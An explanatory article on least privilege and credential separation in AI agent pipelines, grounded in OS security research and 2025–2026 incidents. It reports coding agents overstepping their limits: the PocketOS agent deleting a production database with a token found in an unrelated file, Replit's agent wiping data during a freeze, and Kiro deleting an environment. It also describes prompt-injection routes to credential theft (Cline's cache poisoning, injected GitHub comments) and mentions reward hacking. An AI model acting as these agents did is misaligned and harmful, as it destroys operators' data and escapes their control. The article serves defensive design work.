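# Least privilege and credential separation in multi-stage AI agent pipelines

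## How an agent pipeline is built and what it means to divide its access

A multi-stage AI agent pipeline is a chain of programs, at least some of them run by language models, in which each step, or *stage*, passes its output to the next. Each stage needs access to something outside itself, such as a mailbox, a code repository or a server that accepts uploads. It gains access with a *credential*, a secret such as a password, key or token that a service accepts as proof of the right to act. Credential separation means giving each stage only the credentials it needs for its own job, so that a fault in one stage doesn't spread to the others. Most of the theory comes from decades-old operating-system research. AI developers have new reasons to care about it, including a July 2026 incident at OpenAI that involved a package service shared by its isolated test agents.

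A small software company might automate its bug fixes with three agents. The reader reads bug reports, which anyone on the internet may file, and summarizes each one. The editor uses the summary to change the code. The publisher then builds the new version and uploads it to the public registry from which customers install it. The reader needs access to the bug tracker, the editor needs to write to the repository, and the publisher needs to upload to the registry. The company doesn't want a stranger's bug report to lead to a release on customers' machines without a check along the way.

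### The parts, and where the credentials sit

Each stage is built around a *model*, which takes in text and produces text. The model cannot open a file or contact a server, so the software around it, which developers usually call the *harness*, does that. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes how the two interact. The harness assembles a list of messages containing standing instructions, the task and descriptions of the available *tools*, which are programs for jobs such as searching the web, writing a file or running a shell command. If the model's reply names a tool and supplies its arguments, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the list and sends the longer list back to the model. This cycle repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the harness reaches a step limit.

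Tools that run code usually run it in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment with limited access to files and networks. An *orchestrator* is the program or model that starts the stages and carries work between them. When the orchestrator is an agent, developers call the agents it starts *sub-agents*. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, points out that this layering can divide responsibility among four parties: whoever asked for the task, whatever chose the action, the software that holds the credential and the service that receives the request. If the service checks only the credential, it can't identify who asked for the task or what chose the action.

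Where a credential is stored affects which programs can use it. Often it is in a configuration file on disk, where any program that can read the file can copy it. Another common place is an *environment variable*, a named value that the orchestrator or operating system gives a program when it starts. All code inside the program can normally read it, and programs that it launches inherit a copy unless someone prevents this. Cloud providers offer a machine identity instead. The operator assigns rights to a virtual machine, and code on that machine can request a temporary token from a local service. This removes the long-lived secret from the disk, but two stages on the same machine may then be able to get the same token. A secret store, a server that releases credentials to programs that identify themselves, lets the company grant and withdraw access in one place. The stage still needs a way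 to identify itself to the store, and any secret it fetches is then in its memory.

Many of these credentials are *bearer tokens*, which work for whoever presents them. Any stage that can read one can use it, even if the design assigns it to a different stage.

Agents vary in how far they keep the model from such things. Pirch and colleagues examined four open-source personal agents, of which OpenClaw is the best known. They write that in many such agents, the model, tools, memory and file access all operate in one trust domain, with no more privileged layer underneath to enforce the rules. NemoClaw, which wraps an existing agent in a sandbox, did keep credentials out of the agent's direct reach.

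### Least privilege and the monitor that keeps the key

The company in the example wants to follow the rule of *least privilege*, which dates from 1975. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, by Saltzer and Schroeder, says that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". It argues that the rule limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to audit if someone misuses a privilege. The paper also warns that any mechanism shared between users could carry information from one to another. An environment file shared by three stages is one such mechanism.

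Least privilege limits a program to the access it needs, but some programs need a lot. OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to remote machines, used to keep superuser rights, meaning control of the whole machine, for as long as a connection lasted. A programming error in the code that handled network traffic could therefore let a stranger take over the machine. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, split OpenSSH into two processes. An unprivileged child handles all the network traffic, running under an otherwise unused user identity and with access to only an empty directory in the file system. For anything that requires special rights, the child must send a request to a privileged *monitor*. The monitor has a table of the requests that are valid at each point of the login, and it shuts down if the child sends any other.

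The way the server's private key is handled is most relevant to agents. To prove the server's identity, the child needs a signature that only the private key can produce, so it sends the data to the monitor, which signs it and returns the signature. No request in the interface returns the key. An intruder who takes over the child can therefore obtain a signature at the permitted moment but cannot take the key and use it elsewhere.

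This is called *privilege separation*. (Saltzer and Schroeder's similarly named "separation of privilege" is a different idea, in which a lock needs two keys held by different parties.) After the split, about two thirds of the code, including third-party libraries, ran without special privilege. Provos and colleagues reviewed known security holes and found that the new design would have contained them, including one in an outside compression library that no audit of OpenSSH's own source could have caught. However, an attacker who took over a child process could still open network connections and exploit other machines that trusted the server's address, and the design still depended on the monitor checking requests correctly.

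### Deputies, permission and authority

A division of access can also fail when every credential is in the right place. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the standard example, which Hardy describes as nearly true. At Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, users ran a compiler that could write debugging output to a file of their choice. The company had also given the compiler permission to write to its own home directory, so that it could record usage statistics there. The same directory held the billing records. A user learned the name of the billing file and supplied it as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

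Hardy had trouble finding anyone to blame, because the code that wrote the output was correct when written and became wrong only when someone else later gave the compiler an extra right. The compiler had authority from both its user and its installer, and it could not indicate which of the two a given write relied on. A program in this position is a *confused deputy*. It has more access than its caller, and the caller induces it to use that access on the caller's behalf. Hardy's remedy was the *capability*, a reference that both names a resource and authorises its use. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file but could not give it one for the billing file, because the user had none.

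*Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) shows the same contrast with two Unix commands. The copy command `cp` receives two file names as text, and it runs with the user's access to every file because it must be able to open whatever the user names. The command `cat`, used with redirection, does the same copying with two files that the user's shell has already opened. It also runs with all the user's access, but it doesn't need to. Like `cp`, an agent stage that starts with a full set of environment variables has more access than its particular task uses.

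Dividing access depends on the distinction between permission and authority, which *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) sets out clearly. Permission is a direct right to use something, while authority is the ability to bring about an effect, directly or through others. Suppose Alice may write to the password file and Bob may not, but Bob may talk to Alice, and she writes whatever he asks to the file. Bob then has full authority to write to the file without having permission. The security researcher Alan Karp gave another example in Nicol's mailing-list thread *Permity* (2026). Only the administrator and the web server may read the file that contains a home page, but the server shows its contents to every visitor. Someone who looked only at permissions might wrongly think the file was a safe place for secrets.

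Miller also asks which of these can be computed. Listing current permissions is easy but unsafe as a test, because it misses indirect access like Bob's. Working out exactly what Bob will eventually be able to cause is intractable, since that depends on how every program between him and the file will behave. The remaining option is to overestimate by assuming that each program will do anything its permissions allow. This is safe but rules out many harmless arrangements, so one can then tighten the estimate by accounting for the programs whose behaviour one can rely on.

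That last step matters most in an agent pipeline, because a model is hard to rely on. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a checker that correctly denies access 99% of the time, and notes that an attacker will look for the other 1%. A model trained never to do something will tend to avoid it, but how reliably depends on the input. A few lines of ordinary code that compare a request with a list can also be wrong, but they are wrong in the same way each time, and someone can read them.

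### Counting what each stage can do

*Effective authority* puts these ideas into a form that one can apply to a pipeline. It is the sum of three things: the stage's own grants, whatever the credentials it can read would permit, and whatever other stages will do at its request without a check of their own. In symbols, for a stage $s$,

$$E(s) = G(s) \cup C(s) \cup D(s)$$

where $G$ stands for the grants, $C$ for the readable credentials and $D$ for the unchecked deputies. A "check" here means one that holds whatever the model in the stage decides. The publisher's harness might, for example, refuse any version for which a named employee's approval is missing. An instruction in the publisher's prompt to be careful does not count.

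In the example, each stage has one grant: the reader can read reports, the editor can change code, and the publisher can publish. The table shows how these grants change under four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Reader can | Editor can | Publisher can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate credentials, every request checked | read reports | change code | publish |
| One environment file for all stages | read reports, change code, publish | read reports, change code, publish | read reports, change code, publish |
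| Separate credentials, publisher obeys reader | read reports, publish | change code | publish |
| Separate credentials, editor obeys reader, publisher obeys editor | read reports, change code, publish | change code, publish | publish |

If the company's three agents share one environment file, they still have separate assigned jobs, but each can do all three. This setup is usually chosen for convenience, because the orchestrator loads one file and starts every agent from it. The extra access matters most for the reader agent, since it takes in text from strangers.

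If the publisher follows the reader's instructions, the reader can cause a release without holding the publisher's credential. A check of the secrets in each sandbox would still show them fully separated. If every stage follows instructions from the one before it, the reader can in effect use all three grants, as it could with the shared file.

The reader can gain the authority to publish by copying the publishing token or by sending requests to the publisher, but the second route limits it more. With a copy of the token, it can do everything the token permits, from anywhere, until someone revokes it. If it can only send requests, it is limited to what the publisher's tools can do, the company can log the requests, and its access ends when the publisher stops. OpenSSH made the same gain when it kept the private key in the monitor.

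A pipeline works only if its stages act on each other's output. The editor, for example, is supposed to change code in response to what the reader wrote. The company can choose where in the chain to place a check that does not depend on a model's judgement, and how much a request can do before it reaches that check.

### Misled models and misbehaving models

Two different failures can lead a model to use this authority harmfully. The first is *prompt injection*, in which text that a model reads steers it as if the text were an instruction from its user. For example, a bug report might contain a passage that leads the model reading it to ask for a release. Surapani and colleagues classify this as a variant of the confused deputy, in which untrusted content gains the authority of the human who started the task. A model that an outsider steers into causing harm in this way is a *misled model*.

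Filtering out bad instructions is hard, since agents are useful partly because they pick up new instructions as they work. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that is asked to summarise an issue in a code-hosting system, finds that it depends on another issue, and decides to summarise both. The user would be pleased, but an attacker exploits the same mechanism. The two cases differ in where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task.

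A *misbehaving model* exceeds its permitted scope without any outsider's influence, perhaps because that seems the quickest way to finish its task. In the example, the editor might find that it cannot test its fix against the released package, notice the publishing token in its environment, and use it to publish.

Some defences against injection don't help when the model misbehaves without being misled. In one family of designs, a model writes its plan from the user's request alone, and nothing it reads later can alter the plan. A hostile bug report therefore cannot add a step. But these designs assume that the planner is faithful to the user. If the planner itself adds an unwanted step, the system will carry it out and protect it from outside interference. Tracking the origin of text has a similar gap. Surapani and colleagues want each tool call checked partly on whether the content that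 prompted it had the authority to do so. This is a sensible test for a misled model, but when the model itself misbehaves, there may be no tainted content to find.

Limits on access depend less on why a model misbehaves. Pirch and colleagues treat the model as a completely untrusted component, as an operating system treats a user who may have been tricked, and require the protections to hold even when an attacker controls the model's output. They consider outside attackers, but withholding a credential also works when the model acts on its own account. They therefore put little trust in written rules. The agents they studied keep their guidance, often including security advice, in text files that the model reads, and later text can override it. A refusal by such an agent shows only that the model followed its guidance that time. Christodorescu and colleagues add that an agent that helps enforce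 a policy may try to evade it, because models have a propensity for *reward hacking*, or satisfying the measure of success in an unintended way.

### Why the right grant is hard to write down

Dividing access requires somebody to know what access each stage needs. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can declare the permissions it needs, and a reviewer can compare the declaration with the code. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that a general-purpose agent has no such developer or code, only a model that could carry out almost any program and a user, possibly with no security expertise, who types a request.

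Their example is a request to comment on issue 745 that the work is done. The right policy would let the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, but access nothing else in the user's session. Nobody could have written that policy before the request arrived. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the policy should change. The system could wipe the agent's memory before working out a new policy, which is secure but discards useful context. It could also keep the context and use it to work out the policy, even though it now includes text written by a stranger. In practice, they report, agents typically have uniform access to all their tools, whether or not the task calls for them.

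*SkillScope* (2026), a study of the add-on instruction packages known as skills, shows that even a finer list of permitted actions isn't enough to identify excess privilege. Collecting details of the user's machine and sending them to a configured address is legitimate if the user asked for a report that includes them, but over-privileged otherwise. Granting too much access also has a drawback. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test across 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more privileged tool than they needed in over 30% of cases. The operator had made the tool available, so this is hardly misbehaviour, but it suggests that agents will use spare access if they have it.

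The proposed remedies mostly tie access to the task. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) proposes dividing the work between a persistent agent and temporary agents that each exist for one task and receive only the data for it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to scope permissions to the current task rather than to a lasting agent identity, and to require explicit authorisation for anything more. Christodorescu and colleagues cite some evidence that fine-grained rules work. Progent, a language for writing rules about individual tool calls, cut the success rate of attacks from 41.2% to 2.2% in one evaluation. That figure doesn't show how well the rules restrain a model that misbehaves without being attacked.

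*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) takes the most optimistic position. It argues that companies settled for broad roles because nobody could reissue an employee's access for every task, whereas an agent's task arrives as machine-readable text, so software can compute the permissions on the spot. It adds that an agent, however clever, cannot misuse a credential the system never issues. That last point is right as far as permission goes, but Miller's distinction shows what it leaves out. The reader in the example never received a publishing token, yet it could still publish through an obedient publisher. A pipeline does have one advantage over a general-purpose assistant, because its designer has already decided what each stage is for. A job like "summarise bug reports" is narrow enough that someone can write its permissions in advance.

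Access is harder to limit when a stage legitimately needs a powerful credential. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that needs a key to upload a finished software image. An access rule can only grant or deny the key, so it has to grant it, even though the company wants the agent to use it for this upload and nothing else. In principle, the system could label data to track where the key goes and block every other use. But nobody can yet tell which of a model's inputs shaped its output, so the tracker has to assume that all of them did, and soon all the data carries every label. Until someone solves this problem, either the service has to issue a key that works for only one kind of upload, or a separate program has to hold the key and perform the upload when asked.

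## Coding agents that inherit a developer's credentials: PocketOS and the AWS outage

PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms, had neither arrangement in April 2026. It kept a key with far more permissions than its one job required on a developer's machine, where a coding agent could read it. A coding agent of this kind combines all the stages of a pipeline into one, with the same model reading the code, planning the change and running the commands, usually under the developer's own account.

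### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The agent was part of Cursor, a code editor, and ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote about 30 hours after the event. The agent was doing a routine job in PocketOS's *staging* environment, the copy of the system where a company tries out changes before customers see them, when it encountered a credential mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting a *volume*, the unit of storage that holds a database at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. It found the token it needed in a file unrelated to its task and sent Railway a single request. The request took nine seconds to delete the volume, which held the production database.

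Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. Neither Crane nor Railway mentions outside text that could have steered it, so the model appears to have misbehaved on its own.

Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, but Railway's API accepted it for every other operation too, including deleting production volumes. Crane writes that Railway gave no warning of this when it issued the token, and that PocketOS would never have stored the token had anyone known. The agent had been granted access to staging, but the credentials it could read gave it effective authority over everything the company kept at Railway.

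The deletion also erased the backups, because Railway stored them in the volume they were backing up. Crane quotes Railway's documentation: "wiping a volume deletes all backups". PocketOS's newest usable copy was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

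Crane's post ends there, but Railway later restored the data. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the company also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, whatever the customer's settings. The request had gone through an older part of the API, which deleted the volume along with everything attached to it and made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. According to a summary by the security vendor securityv0, which dates the deletion to Friday 24 April, Railway's chief executive got involved on Sunday evening and restored the data from the disaster backups within an hour. The only separation that worked in this case was between the disaster backups and the deletion route open to customers, so the agent's request didn't destroy those backups.

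### Could PocketOS have had a narrower token?

Crane writes that at Railway "every token is effectively root", meaning that each has unlimited rights. Abdelwahab replies that narrower kinds existed. An account token gives access to everything its owner can reach, a workspace token to one workspace, and a project token to one project, or to a single environment in that project. Railway also supports OAuth, a standard that lets users grant outside applications limited access to act for them. PocketOS's token was an account token, the broadest kind. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest path produced a token with more access than the work required.

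Railway is right that its tokens can be limited to certain resources, but Crane is also right that they aren't limited to certain operations. Railway's *Public API* documentation page lists account, workspace and project tokens, which differ in how many of the customer's resources they can access. It lists none that can only change domains. A project token for staging would have kept the agent away from the live database. But custom domains matter mostly for the live service, so the token for managing them would probably have been a production one, and Railway's table lists no restriction that would stop such a token from deleting a volume.

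Other Railway customers have asked for read-only API access. On the company's help forum, a user called mariocodesforfun asked whether it was available and learned that a token should inherit its user's access to the workspace. A possible workaround is therefore to invite a second user with a lesser role and create the token as that user. Some months later, another customer on the same thread still wanted a read-only token for use with AI agents.

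A customer can't follow least privilege if its provider offers only broad tokens. PocketOS could have worked around this limitation by keeping the token off any machine where an agent worked, or by putting it behind a credential broker that forwarded requests about domains and refused the rest.

### Rules that the agent was supposed to follow

PocketOS's safeguards were written rules. Crane says that the project's own rules and Cursor's standing instructions both required the agent to avoid destructive actions. When asked afterwards why it had deleted the volume, the agent quoted a rule against "destructive/irreversible git commands" and said that it had violated every principle it was given. Git is a system for tracking versions of code, so the quoted rule didn't mention databases, and the agent applied it to them only after the deletion.

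A model asked to explain an earlier action writes a plausible explanation, which may not match what caused the action. This text is therefore weaker evidence than a confession, although Crane and much of the press coverage call it one. It does suggest that the model had the rules in its context and that they didn't prevent the action.

Cursor also advertises guardrails that can stop commands capable of destroying a production environment, though Crane doesn't say whether PocketOS had turned them on. Crane cites an earlier failure of Plan Mode, a stricter Cursor control meant to limit the agent to read-only operations until the user approves a plan. In December 2025, a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in how the software enforced Plan Mode, after an agent deleted files despite an explicit order to stop.

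The agent also wrote that it had guessed a deletion in staging would affect only staging. Crane had assumed that a token made for domains would work only on domains. Railway's API checked neither assumption. It received a valid bearer token and carried out the request, as it would have for an ordinary deployment script. Staging was separate from production in name only, because the agent working there could read a key to production.

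Fortune (2025) reported a similar case from July 2025, in which an agent made by the coding platform Replit wiped live data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. This happened during what its user, Jason Lemkin, described as a "code and action freeze". The agent could still change the live database, so the freeze also depended on the agent obeying it.

### The AWS outage and the argument over its cause

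Something similar seems to have happened in December 2025 at Amazon, which had far more people and money to spend on access control. The Financial Times later reported that Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, had caused a 13-hour interruption. It affected AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers of Amazon's cloud division, AWS, what they are spending. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* recounts that the agent reportedly chose to "delete and re-create the environment" it was working on. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, the Financial Times relied on four unnamed people. One said that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

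Amazon published a rebuttal that blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured *role*, which is a set of rights that a person or program can take on in AWS. It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It described the event as extremely limited, affecting one service in one region, and said no customer had contacted it about the event. It also called the newspaper's report of a second AWS outage "entirely false". Amazon told CRN that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence and that Kiro requests authorization before it acts.

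The two sides mostly agree about what happened to Cost Explorer. An agent reportedly chose to delete an environment, and a role allowed it to. The outage required both, so the dispute is over which to call the cause. Amazon sells Kiro and has an obvious reason to blame the role. Its answer is still more useful to anybody designing a pipeline, because a company can set a role's rights exactly but can't do the same with a model's choices. The comparison with "any developer tool" goes too far, though, because an agent can decide to delete an environment while fixing something small, whereas an ordinary script does so only if somebody wrote it to. Rights that nobody expects to use are therefore more dangerous when an agent has them.

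"Misconfigured" implies that the role was broader than Amazon intended. Docker, retelling the incident, says instead that Kiro had the engineer's full operator-level access because Amazon was rolling it out that way across the company. If so, correcting one role would have left every other engineer's agent with the same broad access. But Docker sells sandboxes for coding agents, and it gives the engineer's exact request and Kiro's reasoning without citing a source for either. AWS has never released its internal report, so the public can't tell whether the broad access was a mistake or the normal arrangement.

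Amazon says it now requires peer review for production access. This would help in both cases, because a second person would check an agent's plan before it affected a live service. Amazon doesn't say whether software blocks access until the reviewer approves or whether engineers are just expected to ask for a review.

### Passwords within the assistant's reach

The PocketOS agent found one token, but a coding assistant described in a November 2026 report collected secrets in bulk. According to *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026), the assistant couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review and read all of the computer's environment variables instead. Across ten sessions it repeatedly read entire configuration files, and it exposed live production passwords and tokens for a human-resources system.

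This evidence is weak. It is unclear who observed the ten sessions or which assistant was involved. The article's tags name NordLayer and its product AI Scout, which lets companies monitor their employees' use of AI. Udinmwen's *Businesses can now see how employees actually use AI* (2026) had covered the product's launch a month earlier. If the observations came from NordLayer, a company selling a monitoring tool chose which ones to publicise. The account also relies on the assistant's own admission, and "leaked" may mean only that the passwords ended up in its conversation. The behaviour is believable given what happened at PocketOS, but ten sessions can't show how common it is.

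Better data exist on a related problem, in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, saves credentials to a settings file. Claude Code asks the developer before running certain commands. If the developer chooses "Don't Ask Again", it saves the approved command, including any password or key in it. The security company Apiiro searched public GitHub repositories for these files and found 2,539 credentials across 1,994 repositories, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026).

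InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) lists 1,122 secrets in local settings files and another 1,160 in old versions of repositories, shared settings and saved agent conversations. That makes 2,282, but The Hacker News gives 1,122 as the number of copies of the file, not secrets, so the exact counts are uncertain. Apiiro also sells security products, but the repositories are public, so someone else could repeat the search. The approval prompt is a safeguard, yet saving the developer's answers created another place on the disk where credentials are stored.

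Some developers seem to give coding agents credentials deliberately. *The New .env*, a study by Radware, another security vendor, found database logins, payment-service keys and AI-service keys in the instruction files that developers write for these agents. In two-thirds of the repositories that leaked a credential this way, the credential appeared nowhere else in the project's documentation, which suggests that developers wrote it down specifically for the agent.

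*Securing Agentic Workflows*, Dartmouth's guide for its developers, warns that sandboxed processes often inherit the developer's credentials by default, so running an agent in a sandbox doesn't automatically solve this problem. Agents that staff build inside office software, such as customer databases and project trackers, also often run on an employee's credentials, according to a Nudge Security report that Markovic (2026) covers in *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it*.

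### Which safeguards at Railway bind the agent

Before the incident, a person who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a program that deleted one through the API had no such period. Abdelwahab says Railway has now added the delay to the API and also postpones the deletion of backups. The post describes several other protections, some older than the incident, which differ in who or what enforces them and in whether they would help a customer who still has an account token on disk.

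| Measure | What enforces it | Effect on an account token left on disk |
|---|---|---|
| 48-hour delay on deletions through the API | Railway's servers | The owner can undo a deletion |
| Workspace and project tokens | Railway's servers, once the customer chooses one | None until the owner revokes the old token |
| OAuth access to chosen workspaces or projects | Railway's servers | None |
| Human review of destructive changes by Railway's own agent | Railway's software | None if a different agent calls the API |
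| Instructions that teach agents how to use Railway | The model's compliance | None if the model ignores them |

The delay is the most dependable of these measures for a customer in PocketOS's position because it works regardless of what the model does. It limits the damage only if somebody notices the problem within two days, and it doesn't reduce the agent's access or protect against the other operations the token permits.

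OAuth also limits what an application can do on Railway. The user picks which workspaces or projects to share, and Railway caps the application's rights at the user's own role, so an application that requests administrator rights for an ordinary member gets only a member's rights. Railway's MCP server, which connects AI tools to the platform, signs users in through the browser, keeps no tokens on disk and offers the agent a fixed set of operations. Abdelwahab concludes that with this server "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue", but that is true at most of an agent with no other access to Railway. The PocketOS agent bypassed the tools Railway had designed for safety by using a token it found in a file.

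Crane also wanted destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete, such as approval by text message or email. Abdelwahab's post doesn't announce one for the API. A confirmation is an enforced check only if it reaches a person through a channel that the agent can't use. Typing the volume's name, another of Crane's suggestions, would slow a person down, but an agent can do it too. Docker makes the same point about yes-or-no prompts, which an agent can answer in milliseconds.

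By August 2026 Railway was telling customers to choose the narrowest token that will work, but the only scopes available were still account, workspace and project. It had also introduced access groups, which let a company limit the projects each employee sees. These groups don't change what a workspace token can reach, and Railway advises administrators to review those tokens separately.

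## AI stages in software release pipelines: Cline and GitHub Agentic Workflows

Software teams divided access within their pipelines well before AI agents arrived. Under *continuous integration*, a server builds and tests a program each time someone changes the code, and many teams let the same system publish the finished version. AI models now do part of this work, such as sorting bug reports and reviewing changes, alongside jobs that hold the keys for publishing software. In February 2026, someone used one of these keys to publish an unauthorised version of Cline, a popular coding agent, even though Cline had kept the key out of the job where its AI model read messages from strangers.

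### What separates one job from another

GitHub Actions is GitHub's continuous-integration system. A team describes each automated process in a *workflow* file, which also names the events that start it. A workflow contains one or more jobs, and each job runs a list of steps on a fresh virtual machine (*Missing Security-Fix Backporting for GitHub Actions Workflows*, 2026). A job is therefore one stage of a pipeline, and its steps share a machine.

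Each job gets a temporary token for the repository, and the workflow file can limit the token's permissions. GitHub stores other credentials, such as package registry keys, as *secrets* and gives them only to authorised jobs while they run. Teams don't always use these controls. *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows* (2026) warns that if a workflow relies on broad default permissions, an attacker who takes over one step can use the token to change the repository.

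Jobs on separate machines can still affect each other. Many load a *cache*, a saved set of files such as downloaded libraries, to avoid fetching them again. The developer gives each cache entry a key, which later runs use to restore it, according to *How Developers Adopt, Use, and Evolve CI/CD Caching* (2026). Jobs also share *artifacts*, files that one job uploads for another to download. Repository settings, including the default permissions, can apply to many workflows at once. If a team runs its jobs on its own permanent machines, one job may find files that an earlier one left on the disk. A job that runs code from any of these places depends on everything that can write there.

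### The bug sorter and the publishing keys at Cline

On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added a job in which Claude read each new *issue*, a bug report or request on GitHub, and wrote a first response. The security researcher Adnan Khan describes the arrangement in *Clinejection*. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the job by opening an issue. The job's repository token had restricted permissions, and its only other secret was the key for calling Claude.

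The job's credentials gave it little access, but Claude could also run shell commands and write files. A stranger could therefore open an issue that misled Claude into running their code inside the job. Khan tried this in a copy of the repository, and Claude ran the code every time.

A separate job, which released a test version of Cline each night, held the publishing tokens. These were for the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, which distribute Cline's code editor extension, and for npm, which distributes its command-line program. To save time, the nightly job loaded libraries from the repository's build cache. The triage job could write to the same cache, because GitHub gives every workflow on a repository's main branch access to it. A job can't overwrite an existing cache entry, and the triage job's token couldn't delete one, but Khan found a way around this. Altered files in the cache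 would then run inside the nightly job, with access to the publishing tokens.

The triage job had little access of its own, but it could in effect publish Cline through the nightly job, which ran whatever the cache contained without checking it.

Cline also didn't fully separate its nightly releases from its production releases. The production job didn't load the cache, but a token meant for the nightly version of Cline's extension could publish the main version, because the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX tie a token to a publisher and Cline used the same publisher for both. npm can restrict a token to a single package, but Cline released both versions of its command-line program under the same package name. Khan recommended a separate publisher and separate names for the nightly releases.

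### The token that Cline didn't revoke

Khan reported the problem privately on 1 January 2026, sent three more messages over the next five weeks and got no substantive reply. He published his findings on 9 February. That day, Cline removed the AI workflows, stopped its publishing jobs from using the cache and began replacing its credentials. On 10 February, an anonymous person emailed Khan claiming to have working npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied the next day that it had revoked all the earlier tokens. It had also checked every release since 21 December and found no unauthorised ones.

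Cline later told Khan that on 9 February it had deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the exposed token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program. According to Cline's advisory, included in GitLab's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), the only change was a new script that installed the personal agent OpenClaw on the user's computer. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and deprecated the bad one seven minutes later. It also revoked the exposed token.

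The release had roughly 4,000 downloads in those eight hours, according to Particle.news' *Cline CLI npm Token Compromise Pushed Tainted Release That Installed OpenClaw*. Cline found no evidence that it had exposed user data, according to the AI Incident Database's *Cline CLI* entry. Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* rates the overall impact as low. The low impact was largely the attacker's choice, since the attacker could have used the same token to publish something far more harmful.

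How the attacker got the token is less certain. Khan saw failures in the nightly jobs between 31 January and 3 February that looked like signs of cache tampering. He considers the AI triage job the most obvious entry point but can't confirm that the attacker used it. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) says that an unknown actor exploited the flaw eight days after Khan's disclosure. Cline had removed the triage workflow by then, so it seems more likely that the actor took the token before 9 February and used it later.

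Cline told Khan that its production releases needed a maintainer's approval, which had "helped reduce exposure". But the approval was a step in Cline's own pipeline, and npm accepted the bearer token from someone who had bypassed it. Endor Labs inferred from the release's metadata that the attacker had used a long-lived token to bypass Cline's trusted publishing process. In trusted publishing, the registry accepts short-lived proof that a request comes from a particular workflow, so the team doesn't need to store a token. Particle.news reports that Cline enabled trusted publishing after the incident, but Endor Labs describes it as already in place. Either way, it doesn't protect a package while the registry still accepts an older token.

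### AI actions that held their own keys

At Cline, an attacker had to move from one job to another to reach the publishing keys. In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan, with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, reported a simpler failure in which the AI job itself held the credentials. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* lists Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent as affected. In each case, text on GitHub misled the model into finding credentials and revealing them through GitHub.

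The exposed credentials included the repository's API keys and access tokens, according to ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), a repost of Guan's account. Anthropic's security reviewer posted its own API key as a comment. The researchers got past Copilot's environment variable filter and network firewall, but a user had to assign the hostile issue to Copilot by hand.

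The risk also depended on the trigger a team chose for the job. OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* notes that, by default, GitHub withholds secrets from a *pull request* (a proposed code change) that comes from someone else's copy of the repository. A team that wants automatic AI reviews of outside contributions may choose a different trigger that makes the secrets available.

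All three vendors confirmed the findings. Anthropic rated the problem critical, paid a $100 bounty and blocked one tool the attack had used. Google paid $1,337 and added warnings to the model's standing instructions, which work only if the model follows them. GitHub paid $500 and called the problem a known architectural limitation. According to SecurityWeek, Guan thinks the attack on Anthropic's product would still work in principle with different text, because the reviewer still has more tools than it needs.

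Removing the shell doesn't necessarily solve this. Microsoft (2026) described a flaw in Claude Code Action that could let a misled agent use its file-reading tool to access sensitive files on the machine running the job. Khan had advised Cline to limit its triage agent to reading files and making a few GitHub calls. That would have blocked the route through the cache, but the agent could still have leaked any secret stored in a file it could read.

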